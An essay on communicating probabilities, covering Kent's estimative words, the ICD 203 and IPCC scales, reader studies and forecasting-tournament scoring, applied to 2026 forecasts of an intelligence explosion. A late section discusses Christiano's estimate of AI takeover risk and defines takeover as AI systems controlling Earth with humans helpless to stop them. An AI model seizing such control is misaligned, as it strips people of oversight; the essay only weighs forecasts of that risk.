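In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned in a formal estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials behind the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he answered 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the other man, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

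The board members had agreed on every word of the text, yet they disagreed about whether the attack would probably happen. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed about any of the others.

Ten years later, in February 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, evaluated a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how people understood the phrase. David Gray, who wrote the report, later said he had meant it as a warning, and that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, also recalled understanding that the plan would probably fail. But David Shoup, who commanded the Marine Corps, thought it should have worked. Supporters quoted the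 phrase in their briefings, and President Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs endorsed the plan. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed that April.

If Gray had written "30%" instead of "fair chance", Kennedy would have had a better idea of the odds, but he would still have needed to know which landing they applied to and what had to happen first. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the Chiefs were judging an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the port of Trinidad. They had also written that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that McNamara told an inquiry after the failure that the Chiefs had thought the chances "marginal" throughout, which is no clearer than "fair". Gray gave his figure fifteen years later, when he knew how the invasion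 had ended.

People still disagree about what a "fair chance" means. *Superforecasting*, by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, made the story well known, and the forecasting company Good Judgment uses it in workshops. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants' interpretations ranged from 15% to 75%. The median was 60%, twice the figure Gray remembered.

Readers agree more closely on ordinary words such as "probably" and "unlikely" than on phrases such as "serious possibility". In an early CIA survey, analysts typically put "probably" at 75% and policy officials put it at 70%. Both groups put "unlikely" at 20%. Phrases such as "serious possibility" are harder to interpret because the adjective and the noun suggest different probabilities.

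### Three official scales

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to fix the meanings of the most useful probability words. They first assigned odds to eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and defined only five probability bands.

The scale never became official in Kent's time. Some officials pasted it on their walls, and others laughed at it. Kent called his opponents "poets", and one of them accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". That would have been a fair criticism of the eleven phrases, but it is less fair to the five bands, which are up to 24 percentage points wide. Kent accepted with regret the poets' better argument that many readers will miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it.

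American agencies took decades to adopt a common scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, according to a CIA article on the trial. The National Intelligence University traces later reforms to the 9/11 attacks and to the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, which used terms of confidence without explaining them. In 2004, Congress required the agencies to check whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually known as ICD 203.

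*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines a separate scale for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. The table lines up the three scales as closely as their bands allow. Kent stated each of his bands as a central figure with a margin, such as 93% give or take 6 percentage points (87–99%).

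| Kent, 1964 | US intelligence, ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| | | Virtually certain, 99–100% |
| Almost certain, 87–99% | Almost certain, 95–99% | Extremely likely, 95–100% (optional) |
| | Very likely, 80–95% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Probable, 63–87% | Likely, 55–80% | Likely, 66–100% |
| Chances about even, 40–60% | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
| Probably not, 20–40% | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
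| | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| Almost certainly not, 2–12% | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Extremely unlikely, 0–5% (optional) |
| | | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |

Different scales can use different words for the same probability. An American intelligence analyst would call a 60% chance "likely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not" or use an optional extra term for anything above 50%, "more likely than not". Kent's scale has no term for 15%, which falls between two of his bands. On the ICD 203 scale, neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

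The IPCC's probability bands overlap on purpose. "Unlikely" covers 0% to 33%, so it is correct even for an event with a 1% chance. But a reader who knows that the scientists could have written "exceptionally unlikely" will assume they chose the weaker term for a reason, and will guess a probability nearer 33%.

In their guidance for the IPCC, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers, such as a range of 90–95% or a full probability distribution, when there is enough information. They also tell scientists not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. This conflicts with Scott Alexander's advice that a person with no knowledge should say 50%. The IPCC's rule is better for a public report, since readers couldn't otherwise tell a well-studied even chance from a lack of knowledge.

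A former practitioner writing in The Cipher Brief thinks analysts seldom consult ICD 203, which sets the official scale, and find it cumbersome. The writer calls it "quite unlikely" that they will consult it, and explains in brackets that this means less than 30% of the time. The explanation is a good idea, but "quite unlikely" isn't an ICD 203 term, and 30% isn't the edge of any of its bands.

### Rating the evidence separately

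The IPCC rates how good the evidence is separately from how likely the event is. Scientists first judge the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Then they judge its agreement as low, medium or high. They use both judgements to assign the finding one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. These levels aren't probabilities, so a scientist can have very high confidence that a well-tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

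Confidence in this sense is close to what the philosopher James Joyce calls the weight of evidence (how much there is), which he distinguishes from its balance (how strongly it favours one conclusion). It also helps readers guess how resilient a probability is to new evidence.

Under the IPCC guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues, scientists should generally have high or very high confidence in a finding before they give a probability for it. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report that and assign neither a confidence level nor a probability. A forecast of an intelligence explosion would probably fall into this group. "Limited evidence, low agreement" would be an honest description, but a planner couldn't tell from it whether the chance was nearer 1% or 60%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a probability or a range alongside the rating.

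Another of the rules suits such forecasts better. When one finding depends on another, scientists should consider rating the cause and the effect separately, because they may know far more about the effect. A forecaster may have little idea when AI systems will do all AI research but still be fairly sure that progress would speed up if they did.

ODNI makes a similar distinction for American analysts, but forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because the combination can confuse readers. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that an attack is likely but the evidence is thin, or that an attack probably won't happen. Two sentences prevent the confusion: "An attack is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one source."

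Experienced scientists have trouble with the distinction too. *Confident, likely, or both?*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, notes criticism that scientists applied the rules inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the differences between the IPCC's sets of terms remained unclear.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. To prevent this, they suggest that each member write down a private estimate before the discussion begins. If Kent's board had done this, it would have learned that its members' estimates ran from 20% to 80% before it chose a phrase that fitted all of them.

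### Below 5%

The scales distinguish poorly between small probabilities. Kent's lowest band runs from 2% to 12%. ICD 203 has one band from 1% to 5% and no term for anything lower. The IPCC uses "exceptionally unlikely" for everything up to 1% and also allows "extremely unlikely" for everything up to 5%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI by 2043 a 0.4% chance, and Nielsen thinks 0.2% is the lowest estimate for the singularity that a reasonable person could defend. On the IPCC scale, both are "exceptionally unlikely", and so is a one-in-a-billion event.

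These differences can matter more than differences in the middle of the scale. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a country $1 trillion. Ignoring everything except the average loss, a precaution that prevents it is worth

5% × $1 trillion = $50 billion

if the catastrophe has a 5% chance. At 1%, the precaution is worth $10 billion, and at 0.01% it is worth $100 million. A government might spend $5 billion in either of the first two cases and should refuse in the third, but a scientist could correctly call the catastrophe "extremely unlikely" in all three. By contrast, the whole of ICD 203's "likely" band, from 55% to 80%, changes the value of the precaution by less than half.

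A low-probability phrase can also sound like advice to ignore the event. Under ICD 203, an analyst would have to say there is "almost no chance" of a disaster with a 4% probability, even if it would kill thousands of people. Kent noticed the same problem with larger probabilities. He wrote that calling something important "improbable" when it has a 30% chance will probably sound more negative than the writer intends. He thought writers could avoid this by adding a few words. A number is usually shorter, and "1 in 1,000" is as easy to write as "exceptionally unlikely".

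One reason to keep the low end of a scale coarse is that forecasters often can't tell a chance of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. This is especially true of the singularity, where the chance that the argument is wrong may be larger than such small probabilities. Asteroid impacts are different because astronomers can measure orbits and count craters. A scale that covers both kinds of event needs the lower bands, but a forecaster of the singularity should rarely use them except for very short deadlines.

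### What readers make of the words

Readers tend to interpret official probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from an IPCC report to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the sentences conveyed. They found this pattern across languages, so poor translation can't explain it. Readers gave answers closer to the official meanings, and distinguished the terms better, when the sentences included a numerical range beside each term.

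This bias makes rare dangers look more likely than the scientists meant. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 25% has at least doubled the IPCC's figure, which is 10% at most. It also makes scientists appear less sure of very likely events than they are. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that people may interpret these terms differently depending on how serious the consequences would be. This makes words a poor choice for the singularity, where the consequences are enormous and people disagree about whether they would be good or bad.

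Readers are more likely to interpret an official probability term as intended when its numerical range appears beside it in the text. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities: Very Likely to Be Somewhat More Confusing than Numbers*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people online. One group saw only the words. The other groups could open the full table in a new window, see the range by holding the mouse over a word, or read the range in brackets in the text, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Only the brackets helped substantially. With them, 66% of interpretations on average matched the official meaning, compared with 32% for words alone.

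A glossary at the back of a report is therefore likely to help little, and even with the brackets, a third of interpretations fell outside the official range. If the writer already has a number, it is simplest to print it and leave out the word. Converting the number to a band would also make it less accurate, a loss that has been measured in forecasting tournaments.

### What numbers do to decisions and trust

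Officials sometimes avoid numbers because they fear a precise figure will make people overconfident. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this by asking national security professionals to judge proposals for risky action. Those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support the action, and more willing to gather further information, than those given words. Friedman concludes in his later book that stating probabilities explicitly makes decision-makers more cautious with lives and resources.

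The experiments also gave the sceptics some support. When participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate. So numbers seem to help people who receive forecasts more reliably than people who make them. A forecaster with no training or feedback could easily write "95%" when "very likely" would rightly have left more room for doubt.

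In April 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams told to be sceptical went as low as 30% or 40%. Obama later complained that the figures "disguised uncertainty". James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, thought such percentages weren't very meaningful because they were all subjective.

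Friedman treats this as a deeper problem than the one at the Bay of Pigs, because here everyone had spoken clearly and still didn't know what to do with the answers. But I don't think it counts against using numbers. Without them, most of the advisers could have said "likely" and believed that they agreed. Obama learned that they disagreed, and he could have asked what the 95% adviser knew that the 60% adviser didn't, or which evidence they weighed differently.

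Another worry is that people will lose trust in an expert who admits to being unsure. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, and some were also told how uncertain the figure was. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

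These were mostly figures that statisticians had measured, with modest ranges. Readers may respond less favorably to a forecaster who says that the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2036 is between 6% and 46%. The results still suggest that she should give the range in numbers rather than write "there is considerable uncertainty".

### "Can", "may" and "possible"

"Can" creates a different misunderstanding. In *Can > Will*, a study of how people use the two words in predictions, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) found that people who say how much can happen tend to pick an outcome at the extreme of what they think possible. But people who hear such a prediction tend to think the outcome quite probable.

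METR, for example, estimates that AI speeds up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 2, but possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3. "AI can triple the speed of research" fairly describes the top of that range, but a listener who takes it as the expected result will overestimate the speed-up by 50%.

"May" is the least informative probability word. "It may happen" excludes only a probability of 0%, and "it may not happen" excludes only 100%, so both are true of an event with a 5% chance and of one with a 60% chance. A forecaster who says "may" therefore can't tell her readers when she has changed her mind. In an earlier example, new evidence raised the chance of an intelligence explosion within ten years from 12% to 30%, but "it may happen" would be true both before and after the change.

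Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate at all. At a racetrack, he wrote, any of ten horses might win, even one with three legs, but a forecaster who knows about its legs can say more about its chances than that a win is possible. He listed "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. Used this way, the word would warn readers to make contingency plans, but it would lose this effect if analysts used it too often. He also banned phrases such as "distinct possibility" and "may well", which hint at odds without stating any.

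Kent's rule reserves "possible" for important events when a forecaster can say nothing more about their odds. The singularity is important and nobody has a reliable method of calculating its odds, but a forecaster can usually say more than that it is possible. She may be unable to choose between 6% and 46% and still have good reasons to reject 0.01% and 99%. If she reports only that the singularity is possible, she withholds the part of her opinion that planners could use.

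Kent also knew why experts rarely admit they can't make an estimate. Their superiors ask what they are paid for, or threaten to go to someone who knows less. His office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that didn't exist yet. The analysts called the figures assumptions and added warnings, then overprinted the tables in red in case someone separated them from the text. A figure such as Chan and colleagues' five weeks for a year of progress, which holds only under several conditions, could use similar warnings.

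### Statements from 2026

Each of these statements about AI has an event, a deadline and a strength, or lacks one of them:

| Statement | Event | Deadline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, September | Intelligence explosion | None | "Could" |
| Clark, May | AI research with no human involved | End of 2028 | "Likely chance (60%+)" |
| Christiano, autumn | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" |
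| Christiano, if people build AI in the fastest and easiest way | AI takeover | Not stated with the figure | "Something like a coin flip" |

Chan and colleagues describe the explosion carefully but give no probability for it. They say it "could" happen, which a critic could refute only by showing that it is impossible. They make a stronger claim about automation. They think AI systems are on track to do most AI research "within a few years", and cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. But "a few years" is also vague. When the CIA survey asked about "next few years", 19% chose two to three years, 30% two to four and 34% two to five.

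What Chan and colleagues do provide is a rating of the evidence on each obstacle to an explosion:

| Obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Further advances get harder to find | Limited data suggest that this wouldn't prevent an explosion |
| Experiments need computing power | Mixed |
| Training needs data | Varies a great deal between fields |
| Some tasks are hard to automate | Indirect evidence suggests that this needn't prevent an explosion |
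| Training runs and other steps take time | No direct evidence |

The best evidence concerns the falling returns to research. Chan and colleagues use a measure of how much each gain in research effort speeds up later progress. After full automation, progress accelerates if this measure is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. The limited data on computing power suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

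This resembles an IPCC report with confidence ratings and no likelihoods. Readers can see where the argument is weakest, but someone who put the chance of an explosion at 5% and someone who put it at 60% could both have signed it, just as Kent's board approved "a serious possibility". They wouldn't have to agree on the probability to accept the recommendations. Collecting better data on automated research is probably worthwhile even at 5%. Restricting research to prevent an explosion would be a much greater sacrifice, and that decision could depend on whether the chance is 5% or 60%.

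One of the 22 co-authors had already published a number for a related event. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was "a likely chance (60%+)" of AI research and development with no human involved by the end of 2028. He gives a word, a number, an event and a date, so readers can check the forecast. They may still disagree about whether it came true, because he describes the event as an AI system that "could plausibly" build its own successor without help, and a system might meet that description without ever building one. Full automation is also a different event from an intelligence explosion. It might not cause one, and Chan and colleagues think an explosion could happen even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

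"60%+" is also imprecise because it covers everything from 60% to 100%. An event with a 60% probability is "likely" under ICD 203 but only "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's main scale.

Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the American government's main AI agency, opened his Hinton Lectures in autumn 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems control what happens on Earth as humans do now, and people trying to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the American military. The event and the deadline are fairly clear, but the probability isn't. None of the three official scales includes "high risk", because risk depends on how bad an event would be as well as how probable it is. Most people would call even a 10% chance of losing control of the world a high risk.

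Christiano avoids putting a number on the chance of an AI takeover because he knows of no quantitative model or reference class that would show whether it was 10% or 50%, so any figure would express somebody's opinion. He does think the chance would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to do that.

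The overall probability depends on how likely the fast route is and on the risk without it. With invented figures of 20% for the fast route and 10% for the risk otherwise, it is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

If the fast route has an even chance and the risk is 30% without it, the total is 40%. Both results are compatible with his coin flip. He says the risk remains "exceptionally high" with realistic policies, which favours larger numbers but doesn't establish a specific one.

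He also thinks an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, which implies a minimum probability. Suppose heart disease would otherwise kill one in five of them. If the chance of dying in an AI accident is p, and the two risks are independent, the chance of dying of heart disease falls to (1 − p)/5. For AI to be the more likely cause, p has to be above 1/6, or about 17%. This is more definite than "high risk", but it applies to a whole lifetime rather than three years, and an accident need not be a takeover.

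Christiano's coin-flip estimate assumed that AI is built in the fastest and easiest way. Rob Wiblin broadened that condition when he introduced a recording of the lectures, saying that Christiano considers the risk "perhaps as high as 50%" without significant additional precautions. Later in the same sentence, he spoke of driving the risk "down from 50%" without repeating the condition. Wiblin also said that a takeover could happen as soon as next year. Christiano does think there is meaningful risk within six to twelve months, but he puts much of the risk further out. Listeners who hear "could happen next year" as a prediction for next year will make the mistake that Teigen and Filkuková found with "can".

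Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the lecture series and is another of Chan's co-authors, gives a figure of 10% and adds that nobody knows how to estimate it. A person can have a best guess and also think it rests on very little, and by saying so Hinton warns listeners that the number isn't resilient. A short quotation such as "Hinton says 10%" omits this warning and leaves readers to guess the event and the deadline. Translating the figure into words would be worse, because a 10% chance is "very unlikely" under both ICD 203 and the IPCC's rules, and "almost certainly not" on Kent's scale.

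## Forecasting tournaments: when exact numbers carry information

Writing "17%" instead of "unlikely" tells readers more only if the forecaster can distinguish events with a 17% chance from those with a 10% or 25% chance. Forecasting tournaments test this ability. Many people give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a leader will lose power by December, and the organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 tournament forecasts to measure how much accuracy exact figures add. Exact figures add a good deal of accuracy when skilled people forecast events a few months away. There is much less evidence about probabilities near 1%, and hardly any about unprecedented events decades away.

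### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

(p − y)²

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Written as a penalty, it is

−ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better under both rules. Friedman and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose Syria's presidency by a certain date. Her scores would be:

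| Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Assad loses power | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | −ln 0.6 = 0.51 |
| Assad stays | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 | −ln 0.4 = 0.92 |

Statisticians call both rules "proper", because a forecaster expects the best score when she states what she believes. If she believes 60%, her expected Brier score is

0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24

Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 100% would raise it to 0.40.

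The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain. If she says 0% and the event happens, her Brier score is 1, the worst possible, but her logarithmic penalty is infinite. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares her to a gambler who bets everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play.

Luck has a large effect on both scores. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions, someone whose forecasts are wrong by 10 percentage points has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities. Over 400 questions, the chance is 2%. He once won his university department's World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 after 64 matches, and concluded that he had probably been lucky.

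### What rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues studied forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which competed between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. The data cover 1,832 people and 380 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as elections, economic growth and North Korean nuclear tests.

Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin and scored it again. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to the official scale of probability words. The table gives the average amount by which rounding worsened the Brier score:

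| Forecasters | Original score | 2015 intelligence scale | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 12% | 31% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 6% | 15% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 18% | 49% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40% | 236% | 562% |

The superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's participants, lost the most because their exact figures contained the most information. A few questions account for much of their average loss. Their median loss was 142% with two bins and 1.7% with the intelligence scale. The percentages are also large because their original scores were so good that a small absolute change is a large percentage change.

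Rounding forecasts to the intelligence scale reduced accuracy by less than 1% for forecasters as a whole. The real loss is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that readers take each official probability word to mean the midpoint of its range, and experiments on those words have found that readers often don't.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that participants used an average of 22 different probabilities in the tournament's second year and 30 in each of the next two. Not all of these distinctions demonstrably improved accuracy. Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins into which forecasts could be rounded without a statistically detectable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was about 11, which makes each bin about nine percentage points wide. Finer distinctions may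 still have helped a little, since the test would miss small effects. A superforecaster's estimate of 17% is clearly better than "somewhere below 50%", but these results don't support a forecast of 17.3%.

This ability also seems to be teachable. After accounting for overall accuracy, Friedman and colleagues found that forecasters were better able to use fine distinctions if they had answered more questions, worked in a team or taken a one-hour course in probability. Education and skill with numbers hardly predicted this ability.

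### Rounding small probabilities

The lowest of the seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14%, so rounding turned everything in it into about 7%. The effect depended on who had made the forecast:

| Change in score from rounding, lowest bin | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, Brier | 86% worse | 32% worse |
| Everyone, Brier | 3.4% worse | 0.5% better |
| Everyone, logarithmic | 1.1% better | 7.5% better |

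Rounding can make a forecaster's score much worse when an event is rare. If an event has a 0.5% chance and the forecaster says 0.5%, her expected Brier score is about 0.005. If she rounds to 7%, it is about 0.009, which is 85% worse. Superforecasters evidently had good reasons for many of their very low figures.

Other forecasters often gave probabilities that were too low. Suppose someone gives each event in a group a 1% probability. Replacing each 1% with 7% improves the expected Brier score if more than 4% of the events happen, because 7% is then closer to the true rate. Rounding helped overconfident forecasters by making their extreme answers less extreme, and it helped more under the logarithmic score, which penalizes such answers more severely.

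A small probability therefore deserves more trust when it comes from someone whose earlier small probabilities were accurate. But an untested forecaster who says 1% shouldn't automatically change it to 7%. The 7% is a midpoint that depends on how Friedman and colleagues divided the scale, and the benefit of changing to it depended on how often unlikely events happened among these questions.

The study also can't show that superforecasters distinguish 1% from 0.1%, since it compares their figures with 7%. In the version with logarithmic scoring, Friedman and colleagues had to change every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% to avoid infinite penalties. Forecasts of 0% or 100% made up 19% of the total.

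Equal bins measure precision poorly near the ends of the scale. In *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, niplav (2023) points out that a bin five percentage points wide treats 96% and 99.99999% as the same forecast, although one allows for failure once in 25 times and the other once in ten million. The blogger recommends converting probabilities to the logarithm of their odds and adding random noise until the score gets noticeably worse. On forecasts from the website Metaculus, the average logarithmic score worsened by 0.01 when the noise was large enough to move a 50% forecast anywhere between about 35% and 65%, or a 1% forecast between about 0.6% and 1.8%. The 0.01 threshold is arbitrary, as niplav admits, but the method does treat a doubling from 1% to 2% as a substantial change.

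The results for the intelligence scale support using narrower bins at the ends. Its lowest and highest bins each cover much less than a seventh of the probability range, and rounding to the scale made superforecasters' forecasts 6.1% less accurate, compared with 40% for seven equal bins.

### Testing a forecast of 1%

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and she is right every time. The chance that none of them happens is

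0.99^300 = 5%

So 300 forecasts without a single event only just meet the usual statistical standard for evidence against her estimate. If the true chance were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no events would be 74%, and if it were 0.01%, 97%. The record is decent evidence against 1%, but it hardly distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%.

Scoring rules can't make up for the missing outcomes. The table shows how much a wrong probability adds to the expected penalty:

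| True chance | Stated chance | Added to Brier score | Added to logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

The Brier score penalizes exaggerating a risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, about 120 times less than saying 60% when the true probability is 50%. A planner deciding whether to build a flood barrier might think the tenfold error far worse. The logarithmic score comes closer to the planner's view, and it penalizes understating a 1% risk as 0.1% about twice as much as overstating a 0.1% risk as 1%.

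But most of that penalty applies only when the rare event happens. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, and another gives each 0.1%. Even if 1% is right, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better under either rule.

Averaging scores on rare events with scores on ordinary ones hides skill at predicting the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that have an even chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the others, and her average Brier score is about 0.125 (lower is better). Another has no insight into the rare events but is moderately good at predicting the even-chance events, and he scores about 0.1. He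 ranks higher, although she would be far more useful to someone worried about disasters.

Calibration can mislead too. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the rest 0.5%, and one of the favourites wins. Her calibration looks poor because one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her average logarithmic penalty is lower than the first forecaster's (0.032 versus 0.056). Similarly, someone who gives every imaginable technological upheaval a 1% chance might be well calibrated without helping anyone decide which one to prepare for.

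Counting correct yes-or-no answers is even worse, because a person who always says "no" to events with a 0.1% chance is right 99.9% of the time. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) therefore proposes testing whether a measure still gives better scores to people who can tell real dangers from false ones as events become rarer.

MacKay describes a scoring rule for events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who states a probability q always receives 1 − q points, plus ln q (a negative number) if an earthquake happens. A forecaster who says one in a million gives up almost nothing in quiet periods but loses 13.8 points in an earthquake, while one who says one in ten gives up 0.1 points every period and loses only 2.3 in an earthquake. The rule is proper, so it gives forecasters a reason to report tiny probabilities honestly, but they must still wait just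 as long for an earthquake to test those probabilities.

Small probabilities are easier to check when researchers can repeat the situation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) studies harmful outputs that an AI model produces so rarely that ordinary tests miss them. The researchers measured how likely each query in a test set was to produce the output, then extrapolated from the most dangerous queries to wider use. They could check their forecasts by running more queries, and their errors, measured on a logarithmic scale, were about a fifth to a quarter as large as those of a simpler method. Forecasters can't check a probability for the singularity this way because they can't repeat the decade in which it might happen.

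### From 76 days to several decades

Exact numbers helped at every horizon in the data that Friedman and colleagues studied, but none of those horizons was long. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, and 2040 is more than 60 times as far away.

The study has other limits. IARPA chose questions that judges could settle clearly, but people already disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Friedman and colleagues also didn't randomly assign participants to answer in numbers or words, so they measured the effect of rounding a number, not the effect of having to think in numbers. The participants were volunteers, and professional analysts might have done better or worse.

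Some critics, including Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare disasters, reject any extrapolation from tournaments to extreme events. In 2022, he and several colleagues argued that tournaments are the wrong tool for such events. They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of record-breaking events from the largest ones observed so far. They argue that being 10% more accurate about next year's temperature does not help someone who misses a one in 10,000 chance of a sudden three-degree jump.

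Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) acknowledge in *False Dichotomy Alert* that IARPA's question writers deliberately chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle extreme risks. They add that finding out who is well calibrated about such risks might take centuries.

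They still think better probability judgements are useful, because a society can't guard against every danger somebody imagines. Without some estimate of which dangers are plausible, anyone could stop any technology by telling a frightening story about it. They ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if warning signs had raised his estimate of the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

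Their own illustration helps show what each side gets right. They suppose that superforecasters and ordinary forecasters both warn of half the events that happen, but that superforecasters also warn of 16% of the events that don't, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. In an invented case where 100 of 100,000 possible disasters are real, both groups would catch 50, but superforecasters would raise about 16,000 false alarms and ordinary forecasters about 31,000. Skill roughly halves the number of false alarms, but more than 99% of the superforecasters' warnings are still wrong, even assuming that their skill doesn't decline for rare events.

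Extreme value theory isn't much help in estimating the probability of the singularity. It works for floods because engineers have records of many smaller floods, but there is no comparable record of smaller events for the singularity. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, even if there is only weak evidence that anyone's judgement is good.

Uniqueness alone doesn't make the singularity hard to forecast. Mellers and colleagues point out that tournament questions were also about unique events, such as the fall of a particular dictator. But forecasters had seen many dictators under pressure and soon learned whether they were right. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, say that tournaments are poorly suited to the largest risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

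In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy, measured on the first 38 questions to resolve, and their views on risks by 2100 were all close to zero. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of argument barely changed either group's views.

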